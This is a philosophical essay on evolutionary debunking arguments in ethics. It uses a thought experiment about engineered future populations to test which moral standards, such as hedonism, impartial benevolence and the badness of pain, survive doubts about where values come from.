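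He proposes a theory of moral feelings to fill the gap. He suggests that horror at the outbreak of a war represents the war accurately because both the horror and the suffering that will follow feel bad. He sketches this theory without fully defending it. The theory is far easier to doubt than the observation that burns hurt, so it does little to support the belief that pain is bad.

Bramble offers a different defence of the belief that pain is bad. Kahane counts this belief among the easiest targets for debunking, and he relies on Street's example of a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking. Such a creature would leave few descendants. Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, points out that this doesn't show that *believing* pain to be bad helped anyone survive, because an animal that already hates pain will avoid it without any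 opinion about its value. The belief could even do harm, by making a parent focus on relieving her own pain while her children needed help. So the debunker has to argue that selection favoured the hatred and that the belief grew out of it.

Bramble then asks whether selection explains the hatred of pain. Hating pain protects an animal only because injuries hurt, and perhaps they didn't hurt our earliest ancestors. If those ancestors already hated pain when they felt it, a mutant that happened to feel pain when injured would have taken more care than its neighbours and left more offspring. On this account, the hatred came first, and evolution made injury painful because of it. Bramble suggests that the hatred existed because pain really is bad, and that even simple creatures could respond to this.

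He discusses a rival explanation, in which the hatred of pain and the painfulness of injury evolved together. A single hated feeling that signals injury may evolve more easily than separate aversions to burns, cuts and falls. He admits that this explanation would debunk the belief that pain is bad. But he finds it implausible, because almost any feeling could have served as the signal, whereas pain seems to deserve our hatred.

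That reply is hard to assess by introspection. Engineers could choose a new feeling, zing, as an alarm and create people who hate it as intensely as anyone hates pain. These people might well say that zing seems to deserve their hatred. If they would, the fact that pain seems that way to us is weak evidence for Bramble's explanation. He could answer that zing would then be pain, but this would make a feeling's painfulness depend on how strongly people are averse to it, which is awkward for him because he wants the aversion to be a response to the feeling's badness. He also needs to explain how an objective value could make a primitive animal hate anything, and he says only that it might happen in some way. He concedes, too, that the early hatred may have had another cause, unrelated to its usefulness or to the badness of pain.

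If Sinhababu or Bramble is right, the people of C can learn that pain is bad as easily as anyone else can. It follows from this claim alone that C is worse than a future with the same contests, the same glory and less pain. C's people might reply that no such future is possible, because a painless victory would be worthless. The claim also gives present people one reason to prefer A to C, but, like Skarsaune's premise about pleasure, it doesn't settle how much pain a victory is worth.

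Sinhababu's hedonism goes further, because he thinks nobody has reliable grounds for believing that anything besides pleasure is good. He has to explain why some people think their own pleasures are bad. His example is someone who condemns his own sexual pleasure, a judgment Sinhababu attributes to guilt or disgust about sex rather than to introspection. He could say something similar about C, where an installed admiration for courage leads people to think their suffering is worthwhile. Their approval would then add to the value of their lives only if it gave them pleasure.

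Hedonism can rank all three futures, although critics of B may not like the result. Suppose pleasure and pain could be measured on one scale, and an average day went as follows.

| | Pleasure | Pain | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Future B | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Future C | 12 | 9 | 3 |

C ranks last, but B, with its contented people, ranks first. If the engineers of C made winning more pleasant, raising pleasure from 12 to 16, C would have a balance of 7 and rank first. Someone who rejects C because of its suffering would then have to change her mind if she accepted hedonism, even though the contests would hurt as much as before.

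Kahane suggests that if we removed evolved beliefs, the accounts of a good life most likely to survive would be ones that evolution had no obvious reason to favour, such as ascetic contemplation, celibate communion with God, or a Nietzschean ideal that might even include revelling in pain. C's love of painful contests has more in common with the last of these than with ordinary human values. This doesn't vindicate C, since its people's love of the contests can be traced to its engineers. But it should worry anyone who expects familiar values to remain once the influence of evolution is gone.

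### Impartial concern

The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick ended *The Methods of Ethics* with a problem he couldn't solve. It seemed rational for each person to pursue his own good, and also rational to pursue everyone's good, but he found no rational way to decide between them when they conflicted. He called this the dualism of practical reason. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) argue in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* that an appeal to evolution can resolve the conflict in favour of impartiality.

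They defend *universal benevolence*, which Bramble quotes in Sidgwick's wording. Under this principle, each person must give as much weight to anyone else's good as to his own, unless he judges impartially that the other good is smaller, or is less sure that he can recognise or achieve it. Their argument has five main steps.

1. Evolution explains why people favour themselves and their relatives.
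2. Evolution doesn't explain belief in universal benevolence, because people who acted on it would have spent time and resources helping unrelated people to survive and reproduce.
3. A better explanation is that people reach the belief by reasoning.
4. The ability to reason evolved because it solved practical problems, but people who have it may be unable to avoid discovering truths that don't help them survive.
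5. So evolution undermines the belief that people have special reason to favour themselves, and leaves universal benevolence standing.

If they are right, universal benevolence escapes the symmetry objection as a mathematical proof might. Just as people in A, B and C could each discover that there is no largest prime number, no matter who designed them, they could each discover that one person's good matters no more than another's.

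Kahane is wary of the second step. He thinks confident claims that evolution *couldn't* explain a belief deserve as much suspicion as "just so stories", the evolutionary explanations invented without much evidence that philosophers often warn against. This is especially so when the person making the claim already holds the belief. He also questions whether evolution supports egoism, the view that people have reason to promote *only* their own good. Our ancestors lived in small groups where a thorough egoist would probably have done badly, so evolution may better explain why most people reject the view. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that benevolence is open to debunking as well. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, revisits the argument and contrasts the stability of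 utilitarian reasons with the vulnerability of egoistic ones, but recommends a more sceptical approach to ethics overall.

Even if evolution can't explain impartial concern, it may explain the narrower concern from which people arrived at it. Kahane imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Somebody tells him that his backyard isn't special, so if he counts any grass, he should count all the grass in the world. The critic has a point about consistency, but if counting the grass in one backyard is pointless, so is counting the rest. Similarly, if evolution discredits a mother's concern for her own children, she can't justify that concern by extending it to everyone else's.

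De Lazari-Radek and Singer think people can see by reason alone that universal benevolence is true, so they could reply that they don't reach it by extending a mother's love. But the grass-counter's critic also uses reason, and he establishes only that *if* any grass is worth counting, all of it is. Perhaps reason can likewise establish that if one person's good matters, everyone's matters equally, though someone could accept this and still doubt that anything is good for anyone.

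De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that universal benevolence doesn't specify what is good for people. The obvious way to fill this gap is to say that pleasure is good for them and pain is bad. Kahane argues that this puts them in a dilemma. A creature that cared about its own good but had no idea what that good was would gain no advantage. So if selection favoured self-concern, it must have favoured it together with familiar beliefs about pain and death. Their shared evolutionary origin discredits either both the self-concern and the beliefs or neither. If de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend the belief about pain by saying that it also seems right on reflection, people who favour their own children can defend their partiality the same way.

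They respond that if every theory of well-being had a debunking explanation, none would have an advantage in that respect, and philosophers could go on comparing their other merits. Kahane answers with the example of cult members who disagree about what makes their leader great, then find out that they think him great only because somebody brainwashed them. They should conclude that they have no reason to think he is great at all, rather than go back to arguing about which of his qualities is the most impressive.

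Bramble wrote his paper to help de Lazari-Radek and Singer out of this difficulty. If people's hatred of pain began as a response to its badness, then the belief that pain is bad has a better origin than partiality has, and an evolutionary argument could discredit partiality without discrediting that belief. Sinhababu's account of introspection would help in the same way. Cosker-Rowland's *Local Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2019) defends the general strategy of debunking some moral beliefs without debunking them all. But de Lazari-Radek and Singer still need a specific reason to treat pain differently, and both available accounts are controversial.

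Impartial concern doesn't rank the three futures without an account of what is good for people, because all three populations could practise it. The people of C, for example, might draw lots for opponents and care as much about a stranger's glory as about their own. Present people who accepted the principle couldn't prefer A merely because its inhabitants resemble them, but the symmetry objection already rules out that reason. To criticise engineers who created C for their own amusement, they would have to compare the value of that amusement with what the contestants lose in the contests.

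A and C would also contain different people. The standard of treating everyone's good equally is fairly straightforward to apply when the same people will exist whatever happens, but it doesn't settle whether a generation that builds A has failed to give equal weight to the good of people in C who will now never be born.

### How the four standards compare

| Standard | Does it escape the symmetry objection? | How does it rank A, B and C? |
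|---|---|---|
| Consistency and true belief | Largely, since people with almost any values have a reason to accept it | It doesn't, unless a population's approval rests on falsehoods or confusion |
| Requirements of agency | Partly, since they apply to every agent, but they may give no reason to create agents | It doesn't, if all three populations can reflect on their desires |
| Badness of pain | Only if the belief comes from something that responds to pain's badness | C is worse than A in one respect; hedonists can rank all three if they can measure pleasure and pain |
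| Impartial concern | Only if people reach it by reason rather than through evolution or upbringing | It doesn't, without an account of what is good for people |

The standards that escape the objection most easily do little to rank the futures. But not every standard that does little to rank them escapes easily, since impartial concern is open to serious doubt and ranks nothing by itself. Combining it with hedonism would produce a complete ranking, although anyone who doubted either part would have a reason to doubt the ranking.

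Minimal standards are more useful for excluding futures than for choosing among them. The people of future D are in constant agony and wish they had never existed. They would presumably still wish this however much they learned, so D fails the test of informed approval. Anyone who thinks that pain is bad also has a strong objection to D. A generation could rule out D on either ground and still have no way of choosing between A, B and C.

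Neutrality and usefulness tend to conflict. The demand for consistency and true belief seems neutral because people can accept it whatever they value. But in the earlier score table each population rates its own future highest, so any standard that ranks A and C one above the other conflicts with the values of the people in the lower-ranked future. If a standard counts as neutral only when it conflicts with nobody's informed and consistent values, no neutral standard can rank A against C.

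Sinhababu and Bramble don't need that kind of neutrality. They think the belief that pain is bad comes from a response to its badness, through either introspection or a hatred older than the painfulness of injury. If they are right, the belief is trustworthy even though its cause is unchosen, and C's people could be wrong to reject a ranking based on it.

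## What makes a causal history a reason for doubt

Sinhababu and Bramble defend the belief that pain is bad by giving it a respectable history. This helps only if some histories are more respectable than others, and philosophers disagree about what makes a history a reason for doubt. There are four main candidates. A belief might be in doubt if:

- *Unchosen cause:* its holder did not choose what caused it.
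- *Even if false:* its holder would have held it even if it were false.
- *No independent support:* its holder has no reason to trust its source, apart from beliefs that came from that source.
- *Evidence of error:* its holder has positive reason to think that its source misleads, again apart from beliefs that came from that source.

The symmetry objection relies on the unchosen-cause principle. Debunkers such as Street and Joyce need one of the other principles, and whether their arguments work depends a great deal on which one they choose.

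### Causes that are also reasons

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, starts with his belief that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy, which he holds largely because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory is both the cause of his belief and his reason for holding it. It would be strange to doubt the belief because White chose neither the name nor the memory. Beliefs about the world ought to have causes that their holders don't control, since a woman who could choose what she saw through her window would learn nothing about the weather by looking.

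A defender of symmetry might therefore look for a narrower class of causes. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) defines an irrelevant influence on a belief as one that doesn't bear on whether the belief is true. Whether an influence is irrelevant depends on the belief. For example, Elise's birth in San Francisco may have shaped her opinions about gay rights without bearing on their truth, but it is relevant to someone else's belief about where she was born.

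This definition excludes Owen's name, but it doesn't rescue the symmetry objection. Vavova points out that irrelevant influences have shaped nearly everything people believe, and that it doesn't seem irrational for careful people to hold careful opinions. She therefore asks separately which influences are irrelevant and which ones should worry anybody. The objection's defender would also have to show that evolution is irrelevant to value. Skarsaune would deny this, since he thinks evolution made nourishing food good by making it pleasant.

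### Beliefs people would hold anyway

The even-if-false principle comes closer to identifying what is wrong with a bad causal history. If C's engineers only wanted a spectacle, the people of C would love the contests even if the contests were worthless. A woman waiting at a bus stop is in a better position, because she would not believe a bus was coming if the road were empty.

But the principle also implies that we should doubt some reasonable beliefs. A man posts a letter on Monday and believes on Tuesday that it has left the village. He would believe this even if the postal van had broken down, yet he is not unreasonable. The same problem arises for perception, since someone who believes she is awake would probably believe it during a vivid dream too.

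The principle is hardest to apply to beliefs that could not have been false. A hypnotist makes a man believe that 317 is prime. Because 317 is necessarily prime, the principle taken literally gives no reason to doubt his belief. As with necessary truths about value, we have to ask instead what someone unsure whether 317 is prime should expect. She should expect the man to believe it whether or not it is true.

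That reading works for 317 because people can easily be unsure whether it is prime. If we suppose that 1 + 1 = 2 is false, it is much less clear what to expect of anyone. Basic values may resemble either case. A person can easily wonder whether victory is worth a broken arm but may find it very hard to suppose that agony is no worse than comfort.

### Guilty until proven innocent

Street contrasts two people who believe something about a nineteenth-century American president, one who learned it from a competent teacher and one who got it from a stage hypnotist. Teachers try to pass on true beliefs about history, whereas hypnotists generally don't. Street thinks that the hypnotised man should give up his belief because he has no good reason to think it true, and that evolution is more like the hypnotist than the teacher.

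Vavova accepts the comparison but not Street's explanation of it. She objects that requiring a good reason to think each belief true, independent of whatever is in question, treats beliefs as guilty until proven innocent. She thinks we should give up a belief only when we learn something that suggests it is mistaken. The hypnotised man still has to give up his belief, because he knows enough about hypnotists to expect them to be unreliable about history.

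Her main complaint is that the stricter rule would also make perception doubtful. It would do the same to arithmetic, because a shopkeeper can check a sum on a calculator, but people had to do sums to find out that calculators work.

Under the stricter rule, the story about evolution is also unnecessary. A skeptic can point out that there are infinitely many coherent sets of beliefs, only one of which is right, and ask for an independent reason to think that it is ours. She can question the people of C in the same way without mentioning engineers, because the challenge would apply equally if nobody had designed them.

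Applied to the four kinds of belief, the principles give these verdicts:

| Principle | Present values | Engineered values | Perception | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchosen cause | In doubt | In doubt | In doubt | In doubt |
| Even if false | In doubt if selection and upbringing would have produced them anyway | In doubt if the engineers didn't care whether they were true | Mostly safe, apart from beliefs such as "I am awake" | Unclear for basic sums |
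| No independent support | In doubt | In doubt | In doubt | In doubt |
| Evidence of error | Disputed as a whole; particular values may be in doubt | Depends on what is known about the engineers, and on what one may assume about value | Safe, except where there is evidence of an illusion | Safe, except where there is evidence of a slip or an impairment |

The unchosen-cause and no-independent-support principles both prove too much, because anyone who uses either against present values has to give up perception and arithmetic too. The other two principles can distinguish between sources, and even between one set of engineers and another.

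### What a debunker may assume

A debunker who adopts the evidence-of-error principle has more work to do, because she has to supply evidence of error. Vavova reconstructs the debunker's argument roughly as follows.

1. Selection favours characteristics that help creatures survive and reproduce.
2. True beliefs about value and beliefs that help creatures survive and reproduce come apart.
3. So selection doesn't track the truth about value.
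4. Selection has influenced people's beliefs about value.
5. So people have good reason to think that those beliefs are mistaken.

The weak point is the second step. Vavova finds it plausible, but only because of her moral beliefs. For example, being suspicious of anyone who looked different may once have helped people, but racial discrimination is wrong, so the useful belief differs from the true one. Someone who had set aside all their moral beliefs couldn't give that example or any other like it.

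The debunker therefore faces a dilemma. If she allows moral assumptions, objectivists can assume that pain is bad and survival is good, and then evolution looks like a fairly good guide to moral truth. If she forbids them, Vavova argues, morality could be about anything, including throwing ourselves off cliffs. We would then have no idea what the moral truth was, so we couldn't say whether useful beliefs tend to be false.

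Koon thinks this gets wrong what people need to know to discover that they are unreliable. He imagines a child, Madeleine, who hears the phrase "morphic resonance field" on television and asks her father whether she would be a good judge of where such fields are. Her father says no. Madeleine now has good reason to distrust any opinion she forms about the fields, although she has no idea what they are.

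Madeleine may seem to be borrowing her father's knowledge, so Koon adds cases that don't require anyone to have such knowledge. In one, which closely resembles future C, people discover that sinister aliens implanted all their moral instincts at birth to make them obedient slaves and consumers. It seems right for these people to stop trusting their moral judgment. Koon considers the reply that they are tacitly assuming that obedience to aliens isn't the highest good. He answers that they can allow that it might be, as long as they don't give this hypothesis much more weight than any other specific hypothesis about what is good.

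How much this establishes depends on how they divide up the possibilities, and their ignorance gives them no basis for choosing a division. They might treat the claim that obedience is the highest good as one of twenty hypotheses, or as one of only two, the other being that it isn't. Someone who rejects the two-way division because many things might obviously be good seems to be using some of the knowledge she was supposed to have set aside.

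The aliens' victims can lose confidence in their beliefs without knowing how likely those beliefs are to be false, though. In the earlier paper Vavova mostly uses "mistaken" to mean false, but in the later one she also counts a belief as mistaken if its holder is unreliable, irrational or overconfident. The victims have strong evidence that they are unreliable, so Koon's example seems to succeed against anyone who says that people can't lose justification for all their moral beliefs at once. Vavova's dilemma still holds against the stronger claim that those beliefs are probably false. To defend that claim, a debunker would need a way of weighing hypotheses about value that didn't draw on anyone's values, and there is no agreed way to do this.

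### Oxford and Harvard

The philosopher G. A. Cohen went to Oxford as a graduate student in 1961, choosing it over Harvard largely because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He accepted the distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean, and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is. Years later he noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept this distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, even though both groups knew the same arguments. He was disturbed to think that, in some sense, he believed in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford.

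Ronald Dworkin would have told him not to worry. If his reasons for the distinction are good, he can count himself lucky to have studied where people appreciated them. Vavova objects with an imaginary experiment. Participants watch a short video and then read some data about whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. One participant concludes that they do and buys her grandmother a dog. She then learns that half of the participants saw a version of the video with hidden cues that made them misread the data. The experimenters won't tell her which version she saw. It would be absurd for her to reply that pets do help and she believes they do, so she was lucky enough to see the ordinary video.

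The experimenter might have watched a doctored video too, but he has no particular reason to think so. Vavova illustrates the difference with two conversations. In one, a friend remarks that we might all be brains in vats. In the other, the friend confesses that she tossed a coin yesterday to decide whether to put you in a vat. The confession makes error fairly likely, not just possible. When a defender of symmetry says that other causes would have given us other values, that seems more like the remark than the confession.

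Cohen's case falls between the two. Vavova thinks he should lose confidence, because he considered the two universities equally good at training philosophers. If they are, and graduates of one tend to disagree with graduates of the other, then something other than the arguments is affecting what students believe, and it may have affected him. She adds that he could keep his opinion if he learned that Harvard's leading philosopher was far more charismatic than Oxford's, since Harvard students would then be more likely to have been swayed by a teacher's charisma.

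White doubts that the history contributes anything here. As Vavova reports his view, Cohen should be troubled because intelligent people disagree with him, and the story about graduate school only draws attention to those people. White tests this with a version in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to believe that any students it had would reject the distinction. White grants that Cohen should still worry, but he thinks that any good explanation of the worry will appeal to disagreement, for instance that clever people at Harvard would have argued the students out of the distinction.

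Vavova answers that a bad influence can be worrying even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator has brainwashed an entire population, its members should be alarmed to find out, even though everyone shares their opinions. Disagreement can also occur without any suspicious influence, as when two people add up the same bill and one makes a mistake. She concludes that learning of a disagreement and learning of an influence are two ways of getting evidence of error. The brainwashing example is a good reason to agree with her. To restore his view, White would have to explain the citizens' alarm by saying that other people might have disagreed with them, which is true of every belief.

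This matters for C, because its people don't exist yet and may never exist. Present people can't be troubled by an actual disagreement with them, only by the thought that engineers could produce people who disagreed. For this to resemble Cohen's predicament, present people would need some reason to think that C's engineers were about as good a source of values as their own evolution and upbringing. Cohen had such a reason, because he knew both universities and thought well of them. The symmetry objection is only that neither origin confers authority. Having no reason to rank two sources isn't a reason to think them equally reliable. Someone who knows nothing about two doctors, for example, has no reason to think them equally competent.

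If present people did meet the people of C, the disagreement could be more serious than a disagreement with a monster. Vavova compares three women who reject your opinion about abortion. Anne agrees with you about other moral and political matters, Beth disagrees about many of them, and Clarisse, a psychopath, disagrees about every moral question. Anne should trouble you most, because you agree on enough to judge that she is sensible and that you may have made a mistake, whereas you and Clarisse share no moral views on which to base that judgment. The people of C feel pain as present people do, and they may also keep promises, love their children and detest cruelty to animals, which would make them much like Anne.

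Some philosophers think none of this need trouble Cohen, because the same evidence can permit more than one rational conclusion. Gideon Rosen gives the example of jurors who disagree about a difficult case without any of them being unreasonable. Vavova replies that a person can still violate her own standards. If a juror who cares about consistency discovers that she believed the witnesses who resembled her and doubted the rest, she has reason to worry, even if another juror could rationally have reached the same verdict.

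In other cases, the worry seems reasonable but giving up the belief does not. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls these "gray cases" and argues that the worry can still give someone a practical reason to do something about it. A woman who learned to despise the contests from her father might be in this position. She has no proof that he misled her, but before voting on whether to build C, she could at least read an account of it by someone who didn't share his opinion.

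### Whether debunking can be kept local

Debunkers in ethics often hope to cast doubt on only a few beliefs, just as the juror had to reconsider only a few verdicts. Cosker-Rowland distinguishes these local arguments from global ones, which aim to undermine every ethical belief. Cosker-Rowland reports that Kahane, Rini, Folke Tersman and Vavova have all doubted that local evolutionary arguments can succeed, because they think such arguments spread beyond their targets, undermine themselves and end in moral skepticism. This can happen through Rini's regress, in which a debunker needs ever more moral judgments to discredit the first few.

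Vavova's version concerns two judgments about runaway trolleys. Most people think it permissible to divert a trolley from five people towards one, but not to push one person in front of a trolley to save five. Greene and Singer suggest that because close-range violence is as old as the species, people evolved a horror of it, but no comparable horror of pulling levers. Since the age of a method of killing is morally irrelevant, they conclude that we should not trust the judgment about pushing.

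Vavova replies that the evolutionary story does either too little or too much. Many people already suspect that there is no moral difference between killing with a lever and killing with a push. They can reach that view by reflection alone, and they should be surer of it than of any theory about their ancestors. For people who don't share the suspicion, the evolutionary story has to discredit the judgment that there is a difference by itself, and it is not selective enough to do that. The concern for others from which Greene and Singer start also evolved. Greene himself says of moral reasoning, "garbage in, garbage out", so the story would also discredit the conclusions they draw from that concern.

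Her own example of a successful debunking is about hiring. Studies found that people reading otherwise identical CVs much preferred candidates with stereotypically white names to those with stereotypically black ones. A manager who knows this, and who agrees that a name is no qualification, has good reason to distrust her feeling that Emily would suit the job better than Lakisha. The bias may have an evolutionary explanation, but the manager doesn't need it to doubt her feeling.

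Vavova draws from cases like these what she calls the inverse rule of debunking: the more an argument calls into question, the weaker it can be. The manager can use everything else she believes about fairness and qualifications to judge whether her doubt is reasonable, but someone who doubts all her values at once has very little left to judge with. The remaining beliefs also have to be relevant. Someone who had memorised the telephone directory would have thousands of other beliefs, but they wouldn't help her decide whether to doubt her values.

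Cosker-Rowland argues that skepticism about local evolutionary arguments is misplaced. One reason to agree is that a belief can have both a general cause and a specific one. A single factory made all of a piano's strings, but damp may have got into one corner of the case. A tuner who learns about the damp has reason to check the strings in that corner, and she can use the others to do it. An evolutionary explanation would be local in the same way if it explained one judgment in a way that didn't also explain the judgments used to assess it. Kahane and Vavova can reply that the explanations offered so far are more like the factory. Their dispute with Cosker-Rowland is partly about evidence, and a well-supported account of how one moral judgment evolved that didn't also explain related judgments would do much to settle it.

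Researchers could also run a local test on the three futures. They could give two groups the same description of C's contests, with the same injuries and enthusiasm, but tell one group that the custom had developed over centuries and the other that engineers had installed it. If the second group judged the contests much more harshly, some of the hostility to C would come from the label. People who agree that the label has no bearing on whether the contests are worth the pain would have to discount that part of their hostility, but they could keep the rest, which the first group would presumably share.

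### Sixty societies

All evolutionary debunking depends on a claim about where people's values came from. *Survival of Defeat* (Klenk, 2018) explains the leading hypothesis, that a capacity for moral judgment could have spread by helping people cooperate. A hunter who shares today's kill will eat tomorrow when his neighbour is luckier, but the arrangement fails if too many people take meat and never give any. People who have internalised a rule against this are less likely to do it.

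Klenk sees two problems here for anyone who trusts moral judgment. What helps people cooperate isn't always good, and different things might have helped them if they had evolved differently. Koon develops the second problem by comparing morality's evolution to a spin of a roulette wheel, in which a tiny change at the start can alter the result. His evidence comes from chimpanzees and bonobos, which share 99.6 per cent of their genes but live very differently. Male chimpanzees dominate their groups and are often brutal, while coalitions of females lead the much more peaceful bonobos. The primatologist Richard Wrangham traces the difference to gorillas, which competed with chimpanzees for food on the north bank of the Congo but were absent from the south bank, where bonobos evolved.

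If Wrangham is right, a few thousand gorillas made an enormous difference to how two species behave. This is suggestive, but neither species makes moral judgments in the full sense, and people can reflect on their impulses in ways that apes can't. And any species clever enough to reflect might have to solve much the same problems of living together.

Cross-cultural studies seem to offer a more direct test. Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse (2019) searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral attitudes to seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. The judgments they found were almost always favourable, and most of the seven appeared in most of the societies.

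The result supports the hypothesis that morality has a great deal to do with cooperation, but a search for attitudes to cooperation can't show how much of a society's morality concerns other things, such as purity or the gods. A record may also omit one of the seven categories because it didn't interest the anthropologist. And the categories are broad, so two societies can both admire bravery but disagree about whether to duel. People can also agree that helping relatives and being fair are both good but disagree about what a judge should do when his brother is on trial.

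For the same reason, the study is little help to present people against C. C's inhabitants could approve of all seven kinds of behaviour, and they admire bravery more than anyone. They disagree with present people about how much suffering bravery is worth, which is a question about priorities.

Agreement among 60 societies is weak evidence that they are right. Parfit gave the reason when he discussed attitudes that evolution would have given everyone whether or not they were correct. The societies all descend from the same early humans, so in Koon's terms they all bet on a single spin of the wheel. Their agreement also isn't evidence against Koon's claim that morality could easily have turned out differently, since a single spin gives them all the same result even if it could easily have given another.

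When societies with the same evolutionary past disagree about honour or revenge, evolution alone can't explain the difference, so a debunker has to look at their histories. She may find an influence that discredits one side, such as a ruling class that profited from the custom. But she may also find that one side changed its mind after hearing from the victims.

To tell whether people agree on values because those values are true or because the same selection shaped them, we would need people who began with different values and came to agree for reasons that neither their genes nor their upbringing predicted. A second intelligent species, descended from solitary hunters with no need to cooperate, would be ideal. If its members came to prize friendship after a few centuries of thought, selection for cooperation would be hard to accept as the explanation. Engineered populations could provide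 similar evidence. If people from B and C, whose designers had wanted quite different things, met, argued, and gradually came to the same opinion of the contests, present people would have a good reason to take that opinion seriously, provided that nobody had designed either group to be easily persuaded.
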